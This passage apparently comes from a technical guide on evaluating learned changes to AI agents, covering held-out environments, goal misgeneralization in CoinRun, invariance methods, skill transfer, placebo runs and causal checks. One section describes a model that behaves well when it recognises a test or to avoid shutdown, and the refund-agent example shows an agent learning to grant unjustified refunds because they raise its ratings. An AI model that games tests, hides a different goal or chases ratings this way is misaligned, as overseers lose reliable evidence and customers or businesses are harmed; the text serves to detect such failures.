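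In another of their runs, Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself and compared several versions on six tasks. The best version scored 0.75, against 0.58 for the original. On all 37 benchmark tasks, it scored 0.563 and the original scored 0.567. With so few tasks and versions, its lead on the six tasks probably reflects the winner's curse more than adaptation. Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a correction for the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*.

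Reusing a test set is reasonable when the owner cares only about performance on the tasks in it. Wang and colleagues also let agents rewrite their harnesses while playing unfamiliar video games, with the aim of doing well at each one. On 25 games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 when it could change its harness and 43.3 when it could not, with the same limit on the number of moves. These scores directly measure adaptation to those games, but they would not support a claim that the rewritten harness helps with other games.

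## Testing in held-out environments

Fresh test cases guard against lucky results and overfitting to a reused test set, but they usually come from the same source as the training cases. If two features always occur together in that source, they will also occur together in the new cases. A policy that relies on the wrong feature will then score as well as one that relies on the right feature, however many cases the test has.

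For example, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It was more likely to report the disease in images from hospitals whose patients were in worse health, so it had partly learned to recognise the hospital. Recognising the hospital would probably still have helped on new X-rays from the same hospitals.

A *held-out environment* is a whole setting, with its own regularities, that the owner keeps out of both training and the search for candidates. It could be another hospital, a shop with different refund rules, or a game with a changed layout. It can expose a false correlation only if it separates features that occur together in the training source.

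### The coin in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the video game CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they weren't trained on. The agent starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a single coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the supply is almost unlimited. But the program always puts the coin at the far right, so testing on more of these levels can't show whether an agent has learned to collect coins or just to run right.

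In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether agents had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

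An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so a score above zero does not show that the agent was pursuing the coin. Shah and colleagues checked for accidental hits when they repeated the experiment with ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. The training levels came from a pool of nearly 100 million, so a shortage of levels does not explain why these agents ignored the coin.

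The agent might have learned to run to the wall and stop there, rather than just to run right, because the coin had always been next to a wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, so it had not learned to stop at the wall.

Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it much more often. In the version by Shah and colleagues, placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agents to find them anywhere in a test level. Some environments need more variety. In a maze game where the reward was near one corner, agents kept relying on its location until the region in which it could appear was quite large.

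Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of these examples to produce the failure. The examples therefore show that it can happen, but give little information about how often it does.

### Designing the environments

An owner can apply the same method to any candidate:

1. List the features that accompany success in the training source.
2. For each feature, build an environment in which it no longer accompanies success, or accompanies failure instead. Keep the goal and the scoring the same.
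3. Check that a person or a known good policy can still do the task.
4. Use some of the environments during development, and seal the rest.
5. Freeze the candidate, then run it and the incumbent in the sealed environments.

The table applies the first two steps to the shop's support agent, which proposed looking up the order record before replying.

| Feature that accompanies success | Environment that breaks the link | What a large loss would suggest |
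|---|---|---|
| Order records are up to date | Some records are missing or old | The agent trusts the record over the customer |
| Most questions are about delivery | Most questions are about exchanges | The agent gives delivery information whatever the question |
| Customers describe one problem | Each message describes two | The agent stops after the first answer |
| Customers who ask for refunds are entitled to them | Many are not | The agent treats a request as proof |

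In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built several such environments in a simple grid world. In one task, the agent must pick up a key. Most keys are yellow in training and most other objects are not, but in the test any object can be any colour. In another task, the agent must go to a particular door, which is usually in the upper wall in training but can be in any wall in the test. They found that the results depended mainly on how many of each method's five training runs had learned the wrong feature, which is another reason to judge a training recipe on several runs.

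Reversing a correlation gives a clearer result than making it random. Suppose a cue points to the correct one of two answers in 90% of training cases. A policy that follows only the cue will score 90% in training, 50% if the cue becomes random, and 10% if the cue is wrong 90% of the time. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit places in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the partner always chose a wrong place, the agent still followed it and did far worse than a random policy.

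An owner has to settle the agent's goal before the test, or the result could be interpreted either way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This is a failure if the agent was meant to find lines, but not if it was meant to find yellow things.

A low score can also mean that the environment is harder. Langosco and colleagues therefore distinguished agents that died or got stuck from agents that reached the end of the level without the coin. Only the second outcome suggests that the agent had learned the wrong goal. Running the incumbent in the same environment also helps, because extra difficulty should usually affect both policies.

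A sealed environment is one that the candidate cannot learn from in any way. In *CoinRun* (2023), one agent kept learning in the test environments, although it received no reward there. That may be a good way to train an agent for those environments, but its results there are no longer evidence about unfamiliar ones. Memory can cause the same problem, because a second attempt could use what the agent learned in the first. To prevent this in *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to start each memory-free run with a new session, an empty workspace and separate memory.

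No list of features will be complete, because owners can overlook conditions that never vary in training. Few owners before 2020, for example, would have listed the absence of a pandemic. Shah and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant trained before COVID-19 that might keep booking restaurants during the pandemic, when people want video calls.

### Counting environments instead of cases

Suppose an owner tests a candidate policy in five shops to learn whether it will help in new ones. Requests to the same shop are related, so 1,000 requests from each shop do not amount to 5,000 independent observations. For a claim about new shops, each shop counts as one unit of evidence, so the sample size is five.

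The standard error of the average gain is approximately:

standard error = √[(τ² + σ²/m) / k]

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gain across environments, σ is the standard deviation of the score difference across cases, m is the number of cases per environment, and k is the number of environments. Running more cases per environment reduces only the σ²/m term. If τ is 6 points, the standard error with five environments is at least 6/√5, or about 2.7 points, however many cases the owner runs.

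With so few environments, the owner also has to estimate the variation from very little data. A one-sided 5% test therefore uses a multiplier of 2.13 instead of the usual 1.645, so the average gain must exceed about 5.7 points to pass. The table assumes that the two policies disagree on 10% of cases.

| Environments | Cases in each | Standard error | Average gain needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
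| 5 | 100 | 3.0 points | 6.5 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 2.7 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 100 | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |

Doubling the number of environments from five to ten helps more than running a hundred times as many cases in the original five. Even with unlimited cases, a test with five environments has 80% power only for true gains of about eight points or more.

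Treating the cases as independent leads to many false acceptances. With 1,000 cases in each of five environments, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a candidate passes if its measured gain exceeds 0.75 points. A candidate with no average benefit across the target population would pass about 39% of the time.

A simpler option is the sign test, which counts each environment as one win or loss. A candidate that wins in all five of five environments has a p-value of about 0.03 and passes at the 5% level. With only four environments it cannot pass, because even winning all four gives 0.0625.

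Testing in only a few environments also gives little information about rare failures. If a candidate is harmful in 20% of environments, a random sample of five will include none of them about 33% of the time. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) similarly notes that standard image datasets have just four or six environments each, too few to meaningfully compare how methods perform in the worst ones.

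These calculations assume that the environments are a random sample from the target population. Environments built to reverse a correlation are not a random sample, so the average gain across them does not estimate the gain in ordinary use. They need a separate rule, such as a limit on how far performance may fall in each one. Testing many cases in a single environment can then be very useful, because the question is about that environment alone. For example, one version of CoinRun with moved coins is enough to show that an agent does not reliably seek coins.

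### Invariance and its critics

A causal relation should hold across environments unless something changes how the cause works, but a correlation that depends on local circumstances will often change. Suppose support requests with complete order records succeed 85% of the time in each of three shops, while requests with photographs succeed 80%, 60% and 45% of the time. The link between photographs and success probably depends on something else that differs between the shops.

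Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a method in 2016. For each set of features, the method tests whether the relation between those features and the outcome is the same in every environment. It keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes. If the method's assumptions hold, including that no hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome, then with a chosen probability the features it keeps are all real causes. Saengkyongam and colleagues extended the idea to policies learned from logged data with hidden variables, and showed that, under certain assumptions, the best policy with this kind of invariance also works in new environments.

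The method cannot separate features that always occur together. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end both lead to reward. Because both relations are invariant across these levels, the owner still needs a level with the coin somewhere else.

*Invariant risk minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) applies a related idea to neural networks. It trains the network to represent the data so that the same final classifier is best in every training environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared it and seven other specialised methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, holding out one environment at a time for testing.

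No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. When the researchers chose the settings using data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and invariant risk minimization 66.0%. Most of the difference came from one dataset, and the two methods were almost equal on the other six. The researchers note that their result does not refute earlier work, because some methods might still do better with similar tuning.

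The datasets may partly explain this. In all but one, the environments differ mostly in how the images look, for example photographs or cartoons, and probably not in how the images relate to their labels. An invariance method may therefore have few spurious correlations to remove. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to their labels. Even there, invariant risk minimization did no better than ordinary training, scoring 51.8% against 52.0%.

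The researchers also chose the settings using data from the test environment, allowing each method 20 looks. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training then scored 58.5% and invariant risk minimization 70.2%. An owner who adjusted the settings on the sealed environment would have seen an advantage of almost 12 points for invariant risk minimization, which had no advantage without those looks.

Later work found some improvements. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) raised accuracy in the worst environment of Colored MNIST by up to 14.3% over two earlier methods, though its average gains were at most 1.0%. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) describes a method that beat ordinary training on most of the datasets tested. But *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) compared methods on five datasets, and ordinary training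 still had a higher average than the original invariant method (62.0% against 60.1%), again because of one dataset. The paper adds that methods with no causal basis can sometimes generalise better.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every training method that aims at invariance assumes some relation between the training environments and future ones, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. A candidate trained with such a method therefore needs to pass the same sealed test as any other before its owner accepts it.

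### Learned skills on other questions and models

Language-model agents often store what they learn as *skills*, which are written instructions added to the prompt. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well skills transfer, using nine benchmarks, four models and four harnesses. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the skills from training tasks, and the researchers froze the skills before testing.

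One benchmark had 124 multiple-choice mathematics questions. A particular answer option appeared in 53 of them and was correct every time. The learned skill included a rule for picking that option.

| Questions | Qwen3.5-9B without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 53 with the recurring option | 11.2% | 71.5% |
| 71 without it | 52.7% | 43.7% |
| All 124 | about 35% | about 56% |

The skill made the model worse at questions that lacked the shortcut, but a new sample from the same benchmark would probably have confirmed the 21-point gain, and the skill would have passed an ordinary acceptance test. With these figures, the skill raises the average score only if the recurring option appears in more than about 13% of questions. For another model, Claude Sonnet 5, it added 6.6 points on questions with the shortcut and took away 4.9 on those without it, so the average effect was zero.

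A different skill failed when the researchers moved it to another model. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, GPT-5.6-sol scored 62.0% without the skill and 13.6% with it. A correct answer still appeared somewhere in 74.1% of its responses, compared with 76.8% without the skill, but the skill made the model fill the answer field with a worksheet of facts. A harness that reported errors did not help, because the worksheet was in a valid format.

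The change of model was only part of the problem, because the skill had also lowered Qwen3.5-9B's own score from 59.7% to 47.9% with that error-reporting harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about two points higher with the skill in the harness where GPT-5.6-sol's score fell sharply, so an owner could not have predicted one model's result from another's.

The size of a gain also depends on the harness. An 18-word skill with the instruction to give the shortest possible answer added 66.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B in a minimal harness but only 2.2 in one with a fixed answer format and error messages. The richer harness already made the model answer briefly, so the skill had little left to improve.

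Jin and colleagues recommend testing a learned skill on the model and harness that will use it, checking subsets of the test for shortcuts, and comparing it with a short skill written by a person. A small test in the right setting can be enough when the differences are large. In one of their experiments, switching to a stronger model only if it scored higher on 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark gave an average score of 57.4, compared with 53.5 for always using the stronger model.

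### Fixes discovered by automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes one of the clearer examples of a result that transferred only partly. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovered.

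| Where the researchers tested it | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tasks used in the search | 0.97 | not stated |
| Held-out mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Held-out coding | 0.47 | worse than no improvement |

On coding, the best method still did twice as well as the human baseline, but this was a much smaller gain than on chat. The method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. That was a single trial with a simple scoring method, so it does not rule out a benefit. Anthropic concluded that such agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they work with, and suggested letting them test on several kinds of task while they search.

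In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a large gain on one benchmark could not make up for a failure on another.

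The agents never saw examples from these benchmarks, and the system completely hid one more benchmark for each behaviour. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. If the methods had been equally likely to help or harm, this would happen about once in a thousand tries. This is good evidence that the search procedure finds methods that transfer, but the evidence for any single method is weaker because it comes from only one hidden benchmark.

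The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so those benchmarks could no longer test the chosen ones without bias. For the final test they used Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and did not use its results to select any method. The chosen methods did better than the original model for almost every behaviour and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

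When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. In a separate experiment on larger models, the agents optimised the Petri scores directly, so those scores are not held-out evidence.

### When a policy can recognise a test

All of these tests rely on the policy behaving as it would in use. A capable model may be able to tell a test from real use, for instance because test requests are unusually tidy or the customers' names look invented. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

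Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical extreme case with two models. One does what its designers intended. The other pursues a different goal but behaves well throughout training to avoid being shut down. The two models get identical scores. Being tested then accompanies good behaviour in every test, much as the right-hand wall accompanied the coin. A new test environment does not separate the two if the model recognises that it is also being tested there.

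Test recognition can distort results substantially even when the agent recognises only some test cases. Suppose a support agent gives unjustified refunds in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of test cases. The test will show a rate of 2%, and adding more cases won't correct the error. Comparing the candidate with the incumbent solves this only if both recognise tests equally often and react in the same way, and a learned change could alter how often the agent recognises tests or how it reacts.

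An owner can make it harder for the model to recognise a test by using real requests in their original format, and can look for signs of recognition by comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in use. Neither method proves that the model failed to notice the test. Good results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than one would expect from the number of cases, though bad results are still evidence of a problem.

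Pre-release tests can also miss a problem because they don't include the situation in which it appears. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured so that the model cannot solve it without breaking the rules. A model can usually solve ordinary hacking exercises within the rules, so they give little information about what it will do when following the rules means failing.

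## Causal checks before acceptance

A candidate that beats the incumbent on fresh cases and in held-out environments is probably better on the declared score. But the comparison doesn't show which part of the change produced the gain, or whether the change worked the way the proposer claims. Suppose the shop's support agent gets six points more accurate after someone adds a line telling it to look up the order record. The gain may come from using the records, or the extra line may help only because it makes the agent write longer answers.

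The source of the gain matters to the owner. If the gain comes from the records, it will disappear whenever the record system is down. If it comes from longer answers, the owner could get it without giving the agent access to customer data. When a change has several parts, the benefits of some may also hide harm done by another.

A *causal check* intervenes on a suspected cause, rather than just observing it, to see whether the gain depends on it. The table lists the main checks roughly from least to most effort. It also includes negative controls because they take so little effort.

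| Check | Cost | Can rule out | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control | Some extra grading | A general shift, such as a more lenient grader | A fault that affects only the main score |
| Matched input pairs | Two runs per case | Strong reliance on the tested feature | Reliance on a feature nobody tested |
| Content swap | Two or three runs per case | That any text of that length would do | That the gain also needs other parts |
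| Removal of one part | One more test per part | That the rest of the policy produces the whole gain | That another part does the same job |
| Random masking | Hundreds or thousands of runs | The same, for many parts at once | Surprises in one particular combination |
| Placebo run | Several repeats of the learning | That uninformative feedback would do as well | That the feedback rewards the wrong thing |

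The owner can run these checks on development cases and save the sealed test for the acceptance decision. If the owner drops part of the change because of a check, the rest is a new candidate and needs its own test.

### Negative controls and matched input pairs

A *negative control* is an outcome that the change should not affect. For example, looking up order records should not help the agent answer questions about opening hours. If accuracy on those questions rises by six points too, something else is probably responsible, such as a more lenient grader or an update to the underlying model during the test.

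*Matched input pairs* are inputs that differ in only one feature. If the feature is irrelevant, changing it should not change the reward or the agent's action. Suppose training raised a model's average reward by 0.50 and made its answers 80 words longer. The owner takes 200 answers the model gave before training, adds 80 words of repetition to each, and scores both versions with the same reward model. If the padded versions score 0.40 higher on average, padding alone could have produced most of the gain.

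That result would not show that padding produced the gain, because the trained model's longer answers may also contain more information. The owner can test this by cutting the new answers to the length of the old ones without removing any facts. If the reward then falls by about 0.40, length was the main cause.

It is hard to change just one feature of an answer. Repetition makes an answer longer but also more annoying to read, so a reward model that rewards length and penalizes repetition might give the original and padded versions the same score, and the test would miss the effect of length. Using two or three kinds of padding makes this mistake less likely.

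A language model's output can also vary between runs on the same input, so the owner should include some pairs in which both inputs are identical. If the agent's action differs in 9% of the altered pairs and 8% of the identical ones, the feature has little effect on the action.

The same method can show whether a policy uses a feature that *should* matter. For example, a refund decision should change when two requests differ only in whether the customer is entitled to a refund.

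### Replacing the content of a memory

An agent that writes notes and then succeeds might have succeeded without them. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, using a small language model they had trained to keep notes in files. The tasks were long enough that the system often had to clear the model's working text, and the model then relied on its files to recover earlier information.

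At the first clearing, the researchers split the run into three copies. One kept its notes, one had the same files left empty, and one had notes of equal length from a different task of the same kind. Everything else was identical, including the task state and the remaining budget.

Blank files lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 points across four kinds of task, and mismatched notes lowered it by an average of 11.5. Each lowered it in all four kinds. Blank files lowered it most, by 29.4 points, in shopping tasks where later purchases depended on earlier ones.

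The mismatched notes are the more informative comparison because they show that the notes have to fit the task, not just fill the file. They hurt performance slightly less than blank files did, perhaps because notes from a similar task still contain useful reminders about procedure. But the gap is only 2.6 points and could be chance.

These losses apply only to runs that had notes and reached a clearing, and about 65% of all test runs reached one. They also don't measure how much of the training gain, from 17.4% to 54.4% average success, came from the notes, because the model probably also got better at the tasks themselves. But an agent can rediscover some of what it has lost, so a swap may understate the value of its notes.

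Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, uses a similar comparison to choose which memories an agent should see. Causal Memory Intervention has the model answer a question three times: without memory, with one memory, and with an altered copy of that memory. The method keeps the memory if the original raises the score and the altered copy does no better.

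In a test on 87 questions about long conversations, useful memories raised the score by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Irrelevant memories made almost no difference, and deliberately false ones lowered the score by 0.03.

Two of the results show how such a check can mislead. Altered copies of useful memories scored only 0.03 lower than the originals. If the alterations had changed the key facts, most of the benefit should have disappeared, so they were probably too mild to test whether those facts mattered. False memories caused only a small loss because the model succeeded on just 3% of the questions without any memory, which left little success to lose. A false memory does more damage when it contradicts a true one, which a test of one memory at a time can't show.

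Choosing memories this way barely improved the final answers, with an average score of 0.846 compared with 0.845 and 0.839 for the two best alternatives. The method used none of the false memories, while those alternatives used more than half, but it had labels marking them as harmful. It also compared each trial answer with the correct one, which an agent in use would not have. It therefore suits an owner with graded test cases better than an agent choosing its own memories.

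### Removing parts, one at a time or at random

The simplest way to check whether a component helps is to remove it and rerun the test. Suppose an agent succeeds 62% of the time with a skill and 55% without it. With 40 runs of each version, the seven-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it is weak evidence that the skill helps. With 2,000 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, and the same difference is strong evidence.

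That many runs for each of 100 skills would be very expensive. *Random masking* tests them all together by including or omitting each skill at random in every run. For any one skill:

estimated effect = success rate of runs with the skill − success rate of runs without it

The other skills are equally common in both groups on average, so they do not bias the comparison. If each skill appears in half of N runs, with a new random choice every time, the standard error is at most about 1/√N. About 1,300 runs would give 80% power to detect a seven-point effect, and the same runs would test every skill. Removing 100 skills one at a time would take more than 30,000 runs for the same power. With either method, the owner needs a stricter error level for so many tests.

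Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, randomly masked skills that agents had written from their own experience. One of their benchmarks, AppWorld, simulates nine everyday apps, such as email, shopping and payments, which the agent operates by writing code. For each of seven language models, the researchers ran 15 development tasks with 12 random selections of skills, or 180 runs per model. Each skill had a 40% chance of inclusion.

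They then rewrote or removed some skills. For each new task, the system also left out any skill that had appeared harmful on similar development tasks. The table shows success rates for the two models whose learned skills they tested with and without this selection.

| Model and test set | No skills | All learned skills | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, normal | 61.9% | 67.3% | 77.4% |
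| GPT-5.1, harder | 52.5% | 49.9% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, normal | 69.1% | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, harder | 47.0% | 63.1% | 69.3% |

On the harder tasks, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with its learned skills than without them. One task was to buy a coffee grinder that would fit on a small countertop. GPT-5.1 failed without skills and with the full set, but succeeded when the system left out two irrelevant skills, one of which was a rule about checking playback on Spotify.

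The final version also had five instructions written by the researchers, so selection was not the only difference. On the normal tasks, these instructions contributed 6.0 of the 15.5 points that GPT-5.1 gained over the version without skills. Rewriting and removing skills added 2.0 points, and leaving skills out task by task added 7.5. On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service, the full method helped five of the seven models and made no difference to the other two.

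A shorter prompt might have caused some of the improvement. To check this, the researchers reversed the rule and left out the skills that had appeared most helpful, and success fell by 4.7 points. Both rules shorten the prompt, so this drop is the study's best evidence that the estimated effects contain real information.

Wang and colleagues also claim that over 90% of GPT-5.1's skills help on some tasks and hurt on others, but the evidence is much weaker. Each estimate for one skill on one task compares about five runs with seven, so its standard error can be as large as 29 points. They counted a skill as mixed if its estimates differed by at least 40 points across the 15 tasks. They report in their appendix that skills with no real variation would almost always pass that threshold.

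A rule about checking contacts before requesting a payment appeared to add 50 points on some tasks and subtract 67 on others. But the researchers made more than 1,500 such estimates for GPT-5.1, and chance alone could produce dozens that large.

The appendix offers other evidence, but some of it is also weak. When the researchers resampled the 12 selections, the estimates for the most variable skills kept the same sign about 70% of the time. The researchers compare this with a chance level of 50%, but resamples are drawn from the original data and tend to repeat its random patterns. With normally distributed errors, estimates that were pure noise would keep the same sign about 75% of the time.

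According to the appendix, increasing the number of random selections from 12 to 30 would raise the power to detect a 30-point effect on one task from 38.5% to 80%.

### Repeating the learning with uninformative feedback

Removing a skill can show that the finished policy depends on it, but not that the agent learned it from the feedback. A *placebo run* repeats the learning with feedback that contains no useful information. The owner might shuffle the real ratings among the conversations, which preserves the share of good ratings but removes their link to the agent's behaviour.

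If real feedback gives a gain of 8 points and shuffled feedback gives 6, only 2 points depend on the content of the feedback. The other 6 may come from practice with the answer format, a longer prompt or picking the best of several versions.

This check needs many runs because learning varies from run to run. If the gain has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, five runs of each kind leave a standard error of about 1.3 points on the 2-point difference. The owner would need about 13 runs of each kind for 80% power. The third gate in the Discovery Certification Protocol is a similar check, in which half of the runs did not receive the true measurements.

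The best-known placebo result comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models on mathematics problems. The usual reward in this kind of training is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training with this reward raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems.

Rewards that matched the answers raised the model's score by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. So only 7.7 points, about a quarter of the gain, depended on whether the rewards matched the answers. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

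In the researchers' explanation, the training algorithm limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one update, often to 20% of its old value. A token at 50% reaches the upper limit at 60%, but the upper limit for a token at 85% would be 102%, so it never applies. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but this uneven limit can cause a small drift towards whatever the model already tends to write.

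Training could then strengthen an existing habit without any information about which answers were right. One such habit, reasoning by writing code without running it, rose from 65% to over 90% of answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that the model had seen the test problems before. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model completed none of the newer problems they used as a negative control, so skill at guessing the rest of a problem does not explain its result on MATH-500.

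They also found that the untrained model did much better without the chat formatting used in training. Most of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the level it had already reached without that formatting. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one in its best format would have shown a much smaller improvement.

Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions so that the model could not have memorised the problems. Correct rewards then gave steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. This fits their explanation, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of memorised problems, because it also changed the type of problem and replaced the usual 0 or 1 reward with a graded one.

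Later studies complicated both explanations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards also produced gains in Llama models, which memorisation of problems in Qwen's training data does not easily explain. They also calculated that the drift caused by the limit is too small to be a useful learning signal. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), however, supports the view that the Qwen models were retrieving stored answers.

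*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on what the starting model can do with its input. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply between strings with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes it as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

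An owner can use a placebo result without settling this dispute. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiment, most of the gain is not evidence that correct feedback taught the model better mathematics. That gain could still have been a real improvement, because strengthening a useful habit can make a model better at new problems. A test on new problems can show whether it was. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition more recent than the model.

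### Interactions and unnatural inputs

The effect of one part of a policy can change when another part is missing. Suppose two skills both tell an agent to check the order record. The agent succeeds 70% of the time with either skill or both, and 62% with neither. Removing one skill at a time makes no difference, so the owner might conclude that both are useless and delete them, which would lower the success rate to 62%.

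Random masking would do better here. If each skill appears half the time, each shows an average effect of four points, because the other one is missing in half of the runs. Neither figure is the effect of deleting both, however. An owner who suspects that skills A and B interact can run all four versions and calculate:

interaction = (both − A only) − (B only − neither)

In this example, the result is (70 − 70) − (70 − 62), or −8 points. The negative sign means the skills partly replace each other. With the same number of runs per version, the standard error is about 1.4 times that of a comparison between two versions, so small interactions are hard to detect.

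Masking also measures each skill with far fewer other skills present than in the final system. In the AppWorld study, GPT-5.1 had 103 learned skills, and a random selection contained about 41 of them. In the final system, selection usually removed only five or six skills for a task. A skill that helps when most others are missing may be redundant or distracting in a nearly complete set, so the owner has to test the final combination as a whole.

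A related objection is that removal can put the policy in a situation it never learned to handle. Luo and colleagues restricted a trained agent that normally used several memory files to just one. Its success on the shopping tasks fell from 97.1% to zero because it kept trying to write to the other files. An agent can learn to work with one file, however. When the researchers trained another agent that way from the start, it averaged 41.8% across all four kinds of task, compared with 54.4% for the agent trained with more.

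Removing a part from a finished policy shows how much that policy depends on it, which is what an owner needs to know before deleting a file from a live agent. Deciding whether to build file storage at all requires retraining without it, because retraining shows how much a part adds to what the system can learn. In a removal test, a realistic substitute such as "no record found" is usually better than a gap that the agent would never encounter in use.

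### Checking the refund agent

A causal check can also confirm the claimed cause of a gain when the gain itself is unwanted. Suppose the refund agent from the simulated help desk is a candidate. Its average rating is eight points higher than the incumbent's, and the proposer claims that it learned from the ratings to serve customers better. The owner could check this as follows, with invented figures:

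1. *Negative control.* Customers who only ask about the exchange policy should not get a refund. The incumbent gives one to 1% of them, and the candidate to 24%. Better service cannot explain that increase.
2. *Matched input pairs.* The owner writes 100 refund requests in two versions, one inside the shop's 30-day limit and one outside it. The incumbent grants 92 of the requests inside the limit and 4 of those outside it. The candidate grants 97 and 81, so it almost ignores whether the customer is entitled to a refund.
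3. *Content swap.* The owner replaces every refund record in the agent's memory with a record of equal length about something else. The number of late requests granted falls from 81 to 9. If the refund records stay but their ratings become low, it falls to 15. The behaviour therefore depends on the stored link between refunds and high ratings.
4. *Removal at the source.* The owner goes back to the memory as it was just after the first unreasonable refund and restarts the learning 40 times, deleting that record in half of the runs. The refund habit appears in 14 of the 20 runs with the record and 3 of the 20 without it. If the record made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur about once in 2,000 tries.
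5. *Placebo run.* The owner repeats the learning with shuffled ratings. The average rating now rises by one point instead of eight, so about seven points depend on the content of the ratings.

The owner swaps all the refund records in the third step because the agent has stored many similar ones by then, so deleting only the first might change nothing. Deleting only the first record works in the fourth step because the agent has not yet added the others.

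The results indicate that the agent learned from real ratings that refunds please customers, and that giving more refunds raised its ratings. The gain is not due to chance or to a longer prompt. But the proposer's claim about better service is wrong, and the candidate should fail the limit on unjustified refunds in the shop's registered plan.

An owner who only needed a verdict could test that limit after the second step and skip the more demanding checks. The later steps help with the repair because they suggest that deleting one record from the current memory will not be enough, and that any new refund with a high rating could start the habit again. The owner could instead store whether each customer was entitled to a refund, and base the score on whether the agent resolved the request within the shop's rules.

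## Trials with real users, release decisions and reversal

Stored requests, simulations and repeated runs leave out how people react to an answer. A customer may rephrase the question, give up, come back more often or tell friends. To find out how a candidate performs with real users, an owner can run a *randomised trial*, which randomly assigns each user to the candidate or the incumbent.

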